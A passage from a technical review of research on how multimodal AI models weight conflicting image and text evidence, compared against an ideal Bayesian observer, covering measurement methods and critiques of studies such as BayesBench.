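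Xie and Alanwar fit separate coefficients for the picture's value and the midpoint of the range given in the sentence. The coefficients don't have to add up to 1, so this version can also show whether something else, such as a prior, influences the answers.

Ma and colleagues regress the model's answer to the text and image together on its answers to the text alone and the image alone, with two weights that add up to 1. Using the model's own answers instead of the cues' true values allows for consistent misreadings. If a model always reads a certain picture as 0.04 too high, it probably makes the same error when the text is present.

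Random errors are a problem for this method when text and image show the same value, as they do in Ma and colleagues' experiment. The regression finds the mixture of the two single-cue answers that best matches the combined answer. If the errors in the combined answer are unrelated to those in the single-cue answers, the best match is the mixture closest to the true value, and its weights are the ideal ones. An unbiased model that ignored the text would then appear to weight it ideally. If the text and image deliberately show different values, the researcher can avoid this problem by regressing the answers on the values shown, which contain no reading errors.

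### The weight of advice

Psychologists had already been using the same formula to study how people take advice. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, describe the standard procedure. A participant makes a first estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight of advice, an index that goes back to Harvey and Fischer in 1997, is

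weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The person's first estimate takes the place of cue B. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) applies the index to advice from AI systems and connects it with reliability. If a person averages the two estimates, weighting each in proportion to how precise it seems, a weight of w on the advice means they treat it as w/(1 − w) times as precise as their own estimate. For example, a weight of 0.75 means they treat the advice as three times as precise. The ratio is infinite at a weight of 1, and weights below 0 or above 1, which do occur, cannot be interpreted this way.

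The experimenter doesn't choose the first estimate, so may not control how far it is from the advice. If someone first says 50, receives the advice 51 and ends at 53, the weight of advice is 3, although the estimate has barely changed. In six experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that people gave less weight to advice that was very close to their first estimate or very far from it. When the advice was close, they often kept their first estimate. Such advice could still make them more confident, so a weight of zero doesn't prove that the advice had no effect.

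Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, recommend replacing the ratio with a regression, because the ratio poses "several measurement problems". An earlier poster on the method, Rebholz (2023), gives the equation as

final = w × advice + (1 − w) × first + error

where w can vary between people and between tasks. In a test of a language model, the same approach could separate a general tendency to follow advice from the effect of particular questions.

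### Estimating an evidence weight

If the answer is a choice, the cues have no distance between them to divide by, so researchers use log-odds. For the photograph of a blue sky and the passage about a grey one, Barua and colleagues would measure the log-odds of "grey" against "blue" four times: with the question alone, with the passage added, with the photograph added, and with both added.

Suppose the log-odds are −1 with the question alone, 2 with the question and passage, and −3 with the question and image. The question alone gives the prior, so the passage raises the log-odds by 3 and the image lowers them by 2. A model that gives both full weight should end up at −1 + 3 − 2 = 0. Adding 2 and −3 would give −1, because both figures already include the prior and the sum would count it twice.

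Barua and colleagues therefore fit the equation

joint = prior + b₁ × (passage − prior) + b₂ × (image − prior)

in which every quantity except b₁ and b₂ is a measured log-odds. The evidence weights are b₁ for the passage and b₂ for the image. One example can't determine both. If the joint log-odds in the sky example were 0.5, the weights could be 1 and 0.75, or they could both be 1.5. The researcher needs many examples in which the strengths of the two cues vary separately, so Barua and colleagues cross six levels of blur with six levels of word replacement.

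The fit uses only the 11 combinations in which at most one cue is degraded. The fitted weights are then used to predict the answers to new examples in the other 25 combinations, which tests whether the weights stay the same when both cues are degraded. Refitting the weights 2,000 times on random resamples of the examples gives their uncertainty. Each resample keeps all versions of an example together because they aren't independent measurements.

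The calculation is simpler for a source that just names an answer. The researcher measures how much adding the source shifts the model's log-odds for that answer, then divides by the ideal shift. A source that is right 95% of the time on questions with four options should produce a shift of 4.04, so a measured shift of 2.02 would give an evidence weight of 0.5. The division fails for a source at chance, because its ideal shift is zero. Guo and colleagues avoid the division by plotting the measured shifts beside the ideal ones for nine stated accuracies from 0 to 100%.

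### Three ways to obtain the probabilities

Log-odds require a probability for each answer, but a model normally gives only one answer at a time. Researchers can read the probabilities from the model's output, estimate them by asking the same question many times, or ask the model to state them.

Language models generate text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. If researchers have access to these probabilities, as they do for models they can run themselves, they can calculate the log-odds without sampling any answers. But answers differ in length, and every extra token lowers the total probability. Barua and colleagues correct for this by averaging the log-probability over the tokens in each answer, which is called *length normalisation*.

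Length normalisation can change which answer the model seems to prefer. Suppose "grey" is one token with a probability of 0.2, and "light blue" is two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9. The total probability of "light blue" is 0.18, so "grey" is slightly ahead, with log-odds of 0.11. After normalisation, "light blue" is ahead by 0.75. The normalised figures are not logarithms of actual probabilities, and Barua and colleagues acknowledge that these figures only approximate the log-odds in the Bayesian equation.

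Token probabilities also depend on spelling and format. Gemma3, one of the models in that study, tended to begin its answers with a capital letter, so it gave almost no probability to "no" even when it was about to answer "No". In an audit of 90 examples, the two candidate answers had a median combined probability of about 3 in 100 million at the token where they first differed. The median rose to 0.6 when the researchers began the model's reply with "The answer is".

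These probabilities are also limited because they describe an immediate answer, whereas many models now write out their reasoning first. Barua and colleagues compared immediate and reasoned answers on the multiple-choice questions that passed the letter-swap check. The answer after reasoning matched the preference in the token probabilities in 75 to 82% of cases. Among the third of cases with the strongest preferences, it matched in 82 to 94%.

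Repeated sampling measures the answers that a model gives after reasoning. Guo and colleagues asked two of their models each question 500 times under each condition and counted how often each model chose each option. With 800 questions and four conditions (three sources and one condition without a hint), this required 1.6 million responses per model, which limited them to small models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training).

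Counts cause trouble when a model always or never chooses an answer, because the log-odds are then infinite. The usual remedy is the *half-count correction*, which adds one half to the number of times the model chose the answer and to the number of times it didn't. For k choices in n trials, the estimate becomes

log-odds = log((k + ½) / (n − k + ½))

This keeps the estimated log-odds finite but also caps it, at 6.9 for 500 trials. Suppose a model chooses an answer 95% of the time without a hint, a log-odds of 2.9, and the hint truly adds 5. The model will then probably choose that answer on all 500 trials, and the measured shift will be only about 4. Guo and colleagues therefore base their main conclusions about the size of the shift on answers with a probability between 10% and 90% before the hint.

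Using the same no-hint trials to estimate an answer's starting probability and to calculate the shift from it can create a false pattern. If a model happens to choose an answer unusually often in those trials, the answer's starting probability looks too high and the shift looks too small, so hints seem to have less effect on likely answers. Guo and colleagues prevent this by using half of the no-hint trials for the starting probability and the other half for the shift, then swapping the halves and averaging the results.

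Asking the model to state a number is the cheapest option and works with any model. It is the natural choice when the answer is a number, as with the marker on the line. Even then, the researcher has to extract the number from the reply. One of Xie and Alanwar's models did not give a bare number when asked, so they allowed it a longer reply and used the last estimate in it. When a model states a probability, rounding can change the log-odds a great deal, since they are 2.9 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%. The stated probability may also differ from how often the model would choose that answer.

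### The effect of temperature

The results of sampling depend on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses tokens with the probabilities it has computed. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and for a one-token answer given without reasoning, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds. This makes little difference to evidence weights from a regression whose log-odds all come from the same temperature, because the weights all grow by the same factor. It matters when the researcher compares a measured shift with the ideal shift for a stated accuracy, because the ideal shift doesn't depend on the temperature.

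At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. Xie and Alanwar used this setting, which removes the variation between repeated answers that studies of human perception use to measure reliability.

The solution is to use a different stimulus on each trial. Xie and Alanwar drew a new marker position each time and measured how far the answers were from the truth. The average squared error includes both consistent bias and scatter. If a model's answers are 0.03 too high on average and scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 0.04, the average squared error is 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025, the same as for an unbiased model with a standard deviation of 0.05. Calculating the ideal weights from this error therefore counts bias as noise. The 100 trials in the earlier calculation must also use 100 different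 stimuli, since repeating a prompt at a temperature of zero adds no information.

### Testing for a precision gain

Switching between cues can also produce the right average weight, so researchers need a separate test for a gain in precision. Scarfe, following an earlier review, calls this gain the essential prediction of the ideal observer model. To test for it, researchers compare the errors on trials where both cues are present and agree with the errors on trials where only the better cue is present.

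The test needs many trials because the standard deviation is expected to fall by at most 29%. The table gives the approximate number of trials needed in each of the two conditions for an 80% chance of detecting the ideal gain, assuming normal errors and a 5% significance level.

| Standard deviation of the worse cue, relative to the better | Ideal weight on the better cue | Fall in standard deviation | Trials per condition |
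|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 29% | 65 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 11% | 630 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 5% | 2,800 |

By comparison, with answer noise of 0.05 and a conflict of 0.1, about 50 trials are enough to distinguish a weight of 0.8 from a weight of 1. Xie and Alanwar's design has about 50 trials without a conflict in each combination of levels. That is too few to test for a precision gain in any one combination, even when the cues are equally reliable.

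Researchers who test for a gain should therefore match the cues' reliabilities as closely as possible. Scarfe cites a recommendation that one cue's standard deviation be at most twice the other's, and notes that well-known experiments have exceeded that limit. In Ernst and Banks's results, combining the cues can be clearly distinguished from using the better one at only one of the four noise levels.

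The comparison must use each observer's own better cue. In *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, Scheller and Nardini (2023) found that 80% of the 45 studies they examined compared group averages instead. Suppose half of the models in an experiment read images with a standard deviation of 1 and text with a standard deviation of 2, and the other half do the reverse. The group average is 1.5 for each cue. If every model follows only its better cue, the average with both cues is 1, which looks like a large gain although no model has combined the cues. In Scheller and Nardini's simulations, this mistake produced false evidence of combination in up to 100% of cases.

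Ma and colleagues calculate a combination of the model's single-cue answers, then divide the error of that combination by the model's error when it has both cues. A ratio below 1 means that the model did worse than the calculated combination. The ratio shows how much of the available benefit the model obtained, but a ratio near 1 is not evidence that the model combined the cues if one cue is so much better that the other could hardly have helped.

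Better performance with both cues than with the better cue alone shows that the observer used both, but gives little information about how it combined them. *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory* (Jones, 2016) compared 14 possible ways of making a decision from several cues and found that many of them predict similar improvements. To identify the rule, a researcher needs the weights as well as the size of the improvement, preferably at several levels of cue reliability.

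## Images against text when the answer is a number

Two studies have compared models with an ideal observer on tasks that present one quantity both as a picture and in text. In December 2025, Ma and colleagues tested nine models on a set of tasks called BayesBench. In September 2026, Xie and Alanwar tested six models using a marker on a ruled line. Both studies found that many models rely less on an image as it gets worse. Xie and Alanwar also made the image and the text disagree, so they could measure how much the models' reliance on the image fell.

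Both studies mainly tested immediate answers. Ma and colleagues asked for a number without any reasoning, and put GPT-5 Mini, whose reasoning can't be switched off, on its lowest reasoning setting. Xie and Alanwar limited most of their models to 24 tokens. A model that writes out its reasoning could calculate a weighted average explicitly, so it might do better. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

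### The BayesBench tasks

Ma and colleagues adapted their four tasks from research on how people judge magnitudes. The model estimates the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of a shorter line to a longer one, the straight-line distance between the two ends of a winding path, or the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks come as an image, as text or as both. The text version uses typed characters for the marker and the lines, and a written description of the route for the path. (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, present a different benchmark with the same name, which tests how models' beliefs change as evidence arrives over a conversation.)

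Each task has three sessions, which use overlapping ranges of small, medium and large values. The prompt includes the model's earlier trials, which reveal the current session's range. People's answers in such tasks are typically biased toward the middle of the range, and Ma and colleagues found the same bias when Llama-4 Maverick estimated line ratios.

The researchers then changed the conditions in five ways that should make an ideal observer rely more on its prior:

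- They blurred every image by the same amount.
- They blurred the images more and more over the session.
- They told the model that the data were noisy and that it should behave like a Bayesian observer.
- They told it the range of ten earlier values.
- They lengthened the history in the prompt to 20 trials.

The blur affected only the images and left the text intact.

### Accuracy, efficiency and consistency

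The BayesBench score is the average of three components. The first is *accuracy*. Ma and colleagues divide the model's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) by the error of an observer that always answers with the middle of the range. This relative error is 0 for perfect answers and 1 for answers no better than the constant one. Then

accuracy = 1 − relative error / 2

The second component, *efficiency*, is the error of an ideal observer that combines the model's single-cue answers, divided by the model's own error when given both cues. This ratio is averaged over the uncalibrated and calibrated versions of the ideal observer.

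The third component, *consistency*, measures whether the model relies more on its prior when it should. Ma and colleagues fit the model's answers with the equation

answer = (1 − w) × true value + w × prior average + error

where w is the weight on the prior. For each of the five changes, the model gets +1 if w rises or stays the same and −1 if it falls. It gets 0 if w ends above 0.9, because it is then almost ignoring the stimulus. With five changes and three tasks, the total can range from −15 to 15, and the researchers rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

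### GPT-5 Mini and Llama-4 Maverick

Most models were more accurate with text than with images, except on the path task, where the text was a long description. Having both cues did not always help. Llama-4 Maverick was most accurate with both on all three tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o improved on two of the three.

GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models, but its efficiency was poor, especially on the path task. Its relative error there was 0.01 from the text alone and 0.2 from the image alone, although no other model read the image better. An ideal observer with those errors would give the image a weight of about 0.0025. Even a weight of 0.1 would more than double the error of using the text alone. When given both cues, GPT-5 Mini did worse than the calculated combination, and Ma and colleagues conclude that it could not discount the image enough.

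Because the text and the image always agreed, the result has another possible explanation. Ma and colleagues attribute GPT-5 Mini's nearly perfect text answers to the small amount of reasoning it still did. If it reasoned less carefully about the route when it also had a picture, its error would rise even if the picture did not directly influence the answer. Conflict trials could separate these explanations. If the image showed a longer distance than the text, an influence from the image would make the answers too long on average, while less careful reasoning about the text would mainly make them more scattered.

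Llama-4 Maverick had the highest overall score, and its error with both cues was lower than the calculated combination's. This is possible because the calculation allows only weighted averages, and Ma and colleagues suggest that the model combines the cues in a more complex way. They found that a random forest, a flexible statistical method that can fit curves and steps, predicted the model's combined answers from its single-cue answers better than any weighted average did. The low error is stronger evidence for their suggestion than the random forest result, because more flexible methods tend to fit better anyway.

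The typed characters may be one reason averaging was not the best strategy. In a row of 20 characters, for example, a marker can only be placed to the nearest 0.05, so the text in effect gives a range. An observer can do better by using the text to find the range and the picture to choose a position within it. The text might also have helped the model read the picture more precisely than it did in the image-only trials. Either explanation would fit the low error.

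Ma and colleagues also estimated how much weight the models gave the image on the line ratio task, and found that many gave it less when it was blurred. But they estimated these weights by regression on the single-cue answers, which is unreliable without conflicts between image and text. Blur makes the image-only answers worse, so the estimated weight on the image could fall even if the model had not changed how it combined image and text.

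### Problems with the scores

GPT-5 Mini had the highest consistency of the nine models, despite its trouble combining text and image. The table gives the scores for each task, out of 5, and their totals. The scores aren't whole numbers, presumably because they are averages over resampled data.

| Model | Line ratio | Marker | Path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
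| Llama-4 Maverick | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The consistency score could not detect GPT-5 Mini's problem, because the score concerns the weight on the prior, not the balance between text and image. For the two kinds of blur, Ma and colleagues calculate it from image-only trials, so a shift toward the text doesn't affect it. A model could get full marks for both kinds of blur while giving a badly blurred image as much weight as a sharp one whenever text was present.

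The score also counts only the direction of each shift. Suppose a model gives its prior a weight of 0.10, which is ideal for how well it reads a sharp image. If blur doubles the standard deviation of its readings, the ideal weight rises to about 0.31. The model gets +1 whether its weight rises to 0.11, 0.31 or 0.85. Ma and colleagues ignore the size of the shift because it depends on how well each model reads images. They could have calculated an approximate ideal shift for each model from the image-only trials, which measure this.

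Small shifts can also be due to chance. If all 15 shifts were equally likely to go up or down, the total would average 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.9. Four of the nine models scored less than that. The rescaling turns a total of 0 into a consistency of 0.5, so a model whose weights changed at random would average 0.5.

The scoring counts an unchanged weight as +1, which favors models that never need the prior. A model that reads the text perfectly can give the prior zero weight both before and after a change, and so get the full score on the three changes scored with both cues present. GPT-5 Mini may have benefited from this rule on the line and marker tasks.

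The instruction to behave like a Bayesian observer describes the data as noisy, although the researchers added no noise to the text. A model that follows this instruction should rely more on its prior, but this makes its answers less accurate if it can read the text exactly. The score is based on the stated reliability instead of the true one, so it partly measures whether the model follows instructions.

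Efficiency also has a weakness. The uncalibrated ideal observer takes each cue's reliability from the variance of the model's answers, which is too small if the model pulls its answers toward the middle of the range. Suppose a model's readings of an image have a standard deviation of 0.10, but it always answers halfway between its reading and the middle. Its answers will have a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the image will seem four times as reliable as it is. Aston, Negen and colleagues (2021), in *Central tendency biases must be accounted for*, warn of this bias in studies that measure cue combination from people's numerical answers. The calibrated ideal observer corrects for it by rescaling the answers, but the rescaling uses the true values, which the model doesn't have.

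Averaging the three components makes the overall score harder to interpret. Suppose one model has a relative error of 0.1, an efficiency of 0.5 and a consistency total of 12. Another has a relative error of 0.5, an efficiency of 0.95 and a total of 4.5. Both would get a BayesBench score of 0.78, although the first reads the cues well and combines them badly, and the second does the opposite.

A model that always answered close to the middle of the range, whatever the cues showed, would also score fairly well, at about 0.67 overall. Its accuracy would be 0.5, since its relative error is 1. Its efficiency would be about 1, because combining two uninformative answers gives another that is no worse. Its weight on the prior would be above 0.9 throughout, which gives a total of 0 and a consistency of 0.5. The components are therefore more informative than their average, and the efficiency score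 is the one that revealed GPT-5 Mini's difficulty.

### A marker on a ruled line

Xie and Alanwar varied the quality of the text as well as the image, with six levels of each. The line had tick marks every 0.1, and the marker was between 0.15 and 0.85. The sentence gave anything from an exact value to a range as wide as "between 0.27 and 0.77".

For each model, the researchers fitted a line predicting the measured weight on the image from the ideal weight across the 36 combinations of image and text quality. The slope would be 1 for a model that adjusted its weights as much as the ideal observer and 0 for one that used the same weight in every combination. With a slope of 0.43, a model's weight on the image rises by about 0.22 when the ideal weight rises by 0.50.

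Xie and Alanwar calculated one set of ideal weights by assuming that the text's errors follow a bell curve, and another by taking the range literally, as a uniform likelihood. The slope was positive for all six models with both sets of weights, but for most models it was much lower with the uniform likelihood.

| Model | Slope, bell-curve ideal | Slope, uniform ideal | Slope, uniform ideal, no instruction to combine |
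|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

The two ideals differ most clearly when the range is wide. If a model's readings of the image have a standard deviation of 0.05, and a reading is well inside a range of width 0.5, the weight on the image should be 0.89 by the bell-curve ideal and almost 1 by the uniform ideal. The uniform ideal better matches the sentence given to the models. By that ideal, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made about two thirds of the adjustment it should have, although it looks almost perfect by the bell-curve ideal.

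A model could give the image 0.2 less than the ideal weight in every combination and still have a slope of 1, so the slope doesn't show whether the weights are too high or too low overall. The average weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49 across the six models, which means at least one model barely used the image. The ideal averages ranged from 0.15 to 0.54.

The opposite error also occurred. When the image was clean and the sentence gave an exact value, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70, whereas an observer that took the sentence literally would have ignored the image. If a sharp marker is at 0.60 and the sentence puts it at exactly 0.50, one of the cues must be wrong, and the model may have had good reason to trust the image. Ranges caused a similar problem, because on 39% of all conflict trials the marker in the image was outside the range given in the text.

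Idefics3-8B and Phi-4-multimodal had the lowest slopes under the uniform ideal and were also the worst at reading the ruler. They are the only two models whose language component isn't from the Qwen family, so the experiment can't show whether poor vision or the different language component caused their low slopes. Size does not explain the whole ranking. Qwen3-VL-32B had a much higher slope than Qwen3-VL-8B, but so did the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

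### Copied midpoints, missing rulers and prompt wording

Depending on the model, 39 to 78% of answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. Given "between 0.42 and 0.62", for example, the model would answer 0.52. This is the natural answer from the sentence alone, but a legible image should usually change it. If the sentence gives an exact value and is taken literally, the ideal response is to repeat that value, but only a sixth of the combinations had such a sentence. A weight of 0.3 on the image may therefore mean that the model relied only on the text on most trials and read the image on the others.

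Models also tend to repeat a few numbers when they have only an image. Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, asked models for the slant of surfaces covered in dots, where the only clue was how the dots changed in size and shape. The answers clustered at values such as 0 and 45 degrees and hardly depended on the actual slant. Often, more than half of a model's answers were the same number. Moondream, a small open model, sometimes repeated the "−23°" that the prompt gave as an example of the answer format.

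The models nevertheless contained information about slant. The researchers found a strong correlation between slant and the activity of the image-processing components in four models, and concluded that the difficulty was in expressing slant as a number. After training on labelled examples, one model's average error fell from 48 to 5 degrees, and the number of different answers it gave to 400 test images rose from 3 to 171. A similar difficulty could lower a model's measured weight on an image. If a model can detect a position in an image but can't easily put it into digits, it may repeat the digits from an accompanying sentence even if it doesn't otherwise favour text.

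Xie and Alanwar's results on images without a ruler are consistent with this. Without the ruler, the marker is still visible, but there are no labels to help turn its position into a number. The typical error on image-only trials then ranged from 0.07 to 0.55, depending on the model and the noise level. Some of the answers were worse than always guessing 0.5, which would have given an error of about 0.20. In the conflict trials, the five models tested gave the image an average weight of 0.00 to 0.07, compared with an ideal of 0.02 to 0.20.

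Xie and Alanwar conclude that models ignore a coarse image altogether instead of giving it less weight. The evidence is limited because the ideal weights were small. A model that gave the image no weight where the ideal was 0.02 would lose almost nothing. The conclusion is more convincing where the ideal was close to 0.20.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. The main experiment's prompt told the models to combine the two sources. When the researchers removed this instruction, the slope rose for four of the five models they retested, as the last column of the table shows. The slope for Phi-4-multimodal rose from 0.11 to 0.29, which put it ahead of Idefics3-8B. The uncertainty intervals for the original slopes were at most 0.13 wide, so the changes of 0.15 to 0.18 for three models are probably real. It is unclear why an instruction to combine the sources would make the weights less sensitive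 to how reliable each source is, but it may encourage models to use a fixed compromise regardless of the sources' quality. A slope measured with one prompt describes the model with that prompt, and small differences between models could disappear with another.

### Recoloured objects and robot instructions

In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar tested a conflict between an image and what a model already associates with a word. They recoloured objects in photographs, for example to make a banana purple, and asked for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object" inside a box. The six models reported the colour in the photograph on 64 to 79% of clean images. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by 0.04 to 0.09, and for five of the models this reduction was proportionally larger when the researchers drained colour from the photograph. An ideal observer's answers would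 shift in the same direction. The researchers' calculation of the ideal response was wrong by up to 0.32 for objects with no typical colour, where the prior shouldn't matter, so they make no claim about how close the models came to the ideal.

Xie and Alanwar's last experiment used robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In a simulated scene that allowed ten different tasks, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT carried out the instructed task on 97% of trials, even when the researchers replaced the usual instruction with one for a different task. In other scenes, the instruction was redundant during training because the arrangement of objects always indicated the task. In those scenes, the policy almost completely ignored swapped instructions and carried out the usual task on 97 to 100% of trials. A second policy, π0.5, followed the swapped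 instruction on 28% of such trials and completed neither task on 42%. But policies did not always ignore redundant instructions. When the researchers retrained OpenVLA-OFT's base model with a coloured square in each image that identified the task, the new policy ignored the square and still followed conflicting instructions on 92% of trials. They suggest that the base model could already use instructions, so it did not need to learn the new cue. If two cues always agree during training and either is sufficient, a policy can do equally well using only one, and the training does not teach it how to weight them when they conflict.

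## Images against text when the answer is a choice

When a photograph shows a blue sky and a passage describes a grey one, a model asked for the sky's colour has to choose between them. Researchers disagree about whether models usually follow the image or the text.

### Conflicting findings

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, reported a "blind faith in text". They gave ten models questions about images, together with passages that GPT-4o had written to support a wrong answer, and warned the models that the text might contain errors. For some everyday photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave one answer from the image alone and a different one from the passage alone. When it was given both and repeated one of those answers, it repeated the text-based one 86% of the time. Its accuracy on the photographs fell from 79% without a passage to 29% with a misleading one.

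But a general trust in text can't explain some of the same study's results. On the photographs, Claude Haiku followed the text 83% of the time and Claude Sonnet only 10%. Qwen2-VL-7B followed it 70% of the time on maths problems with figures, but only 3% when it had to identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's code.

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, found the opposite bias in two of four models. They paired pictures with false captions and asked the models to report either the picture's content or the caption's. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when reporting captions than when reporting pictures, which the researchers called a "blind faith" in the image. Since the prompt specified which source to report, the errors show that a model failed to ignore the other source,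 which is not quite the same as trusting it more.

*Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that accept text, images and sound. When all three disagreed, eight of the models chose the image's answer more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it on 72% of items and the text's answer on 7%. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that most of 20 models favoured text, but Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 leaned toward images. In every model family compared, larger models favoured images more than smaller ones did. *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) found that models favoured text on simple questions and shifted toward images as the questions became more complex.

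### Relative uncertainty

Part of the disagreement comes from how easily a model can read each source. In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models about a shape's colour and varied the difficulty of the picture and the passage separately. They made the picture harder by shrinking or partly covering the shape, and the passage harder by replacing a plain statement of the colour with a clue, such as that the shape is the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings.

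They measured a model's uncertainty about each source alone by the *entropy* of its answer, which is near zero when one answer has almost all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Then they calculated

relative uncertainty = 2 × (text entropy − image entropy) / (text entropy + image entropy)

If the text's entropy is 0.2 and the image's is 0.6, the relative uncertainty is −1, which means the text is clearer to the model. All six models became steadily less likely to follow the text as relative uncertainty rose.

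The models differed in their *balance point*, the relative uncertainty at which they followed text and image equally often. It was near or above zero for the LLaVA models and below zero for the Qwen models, which followed the text half the time only if it was clearer than the image. Counting how often a model followed each source can hide this preference. Qwen2.5-VL had a stronger preference for images than Qwen2-VL, judging by their balance points, but Qwen2-VL followed the image more often, largely because the image was clearer to it than the text in more cases.

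A smooth curve of this kind doesn't show how a model reaches its answer. A model that adds up the evidence from both sources could produce it, but so could one that always follows the source it is less uncertain about, with some bias against one of them. Relative uncertainty also discards the absolute amounts, so entropies of 0.02 and 0.06 give −1 too, even though the model is almost certain about both sources.

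### Separating evidence from weight

Barua and colleagues designed their experiment to find the combination rule. They assembled 2,765 questions, each with an image and a passage that support different answers. Of these, 1,000 concern scanned documents, 1,000 everyday photographs and 765 other real-world scenes. In one document question, the image shows invoice number 100001 but the passage gives 52479. Most of the passages for documents and photographs come from Deng and colleagues' benchmark, so the results are directly relevant to the claim of blind faith.

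The researchers tested four small open-weight models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. As expected, across the 36 combinations of blur and word replacement, blurring the image moved preferences toward the text, and replacing words in the text moved them toward the image. The effect depended on the material. A blur of only 2 pixels switched Qwen3.5's average preference from image to text on documents, where the answer is often in small print, but its preference changed more gradually on the other two sets.

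To explain these shifts, they started from Bayes' rule. Let T be the answer that the text supports and V the answer that the image supports. After seeing both sources, a Bayesian observer has log-odds for T against V of

joint = log [P(passage and image | T) / P(passage and image | V)] + prior

The derivation then assumes that the model treats the passage and the image as independent once the answer is fixed. The first term splits into two, because independent evidence adds on the log-odds scale:

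joint = text evidence + image evidence + prior

With the passage alone, the log-odds are the text evidence plus the prior, so subtracting the prior isolates the evidence from each source. The researchers fitted an equation of the same form, but multiplied each kind of evidence by its own evidence weight.

The two weights are the same for every item in a dataset and every level of damage, so blurring an image lowers its evidence but not its weight. If the model chooses the text's answer, in the equation that choice can therefore come from a more convincing passage, a higher weight on text or a prior that already favoured that answer.

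### Rival rules

Other rules could make a model's preferences follow the clearer source. The model might give the answer supported by whichever source makes it more confident, or it might add the two pieces of evidence with both weights equal to 1.

These rules can make very different predictions. For Qwen3.5 on undamaged photographs, the text evidence averaged 6.13 in favour of T, while the image evidence and the prior averaged 3.01 and 0.15 in favour of V. On an item with these values, following the more confident source gives log-odds of 5.98, or a 99.7% probability of choosing T over V. Adding the evidence unweighted gives 2.97, or 95%. With the fitted weights of 0.43 for text and 0.76 for images, the log-odds are only 0.18, or 55%.

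Barua and colleagues also tried two more flexible rules. One adds an interaction term, the product of the two kinds of evidence, so that a passage's influence can depend on how convincing the image is. The other, a free regression, fits a coefficient for the prior and adds a constant. The table shows each rule's R², the share of the variance in joint log-odds it accounted for, averaged over the three datasets.

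| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3.5 | Gemma3 | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Both weights equal to 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Two fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Two fitted weights and an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Free regression | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Fitting the two weights improved the predictions a great deal, but adding more flexibility hardly helped. The interaction term raised R² by at most 0.001, which supports the assumption that the models treat the sources as independent. The free regression raised it by at most 0.017 and revealed one departure from Bayes' rule. The rule requires a coefficient of 1 for the prior, but Qwen3.5's was between 0.53 and 0.66, so its initial leaning counted for less than it should have.

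The researchers conclude that models blend the two sources instead of deferring to one. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the successful rule, a weighted sum, has two fitted weights, while the rule of following the more confident source has none. Adding the evidence at face value, which also uses no fitted weights, beat following the more confident source by only about 0.03 for three of the four models, and it did slightly worse for those three on real-world scenes. A fairer comparison would also fit weights for the rule of following one source, so that a model might, for example, follow the passage only if it was twice as convincing as the image. The researchers did not test such a rule, but they did fit a random forest, which could have approximated one. The random forest improved on the weighted sum by at most 0.015, so few other rules based on the same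 measurements could predict much better, although a weighted rule for choosing one source might do about as well.

### New combinations and new kinds of damage

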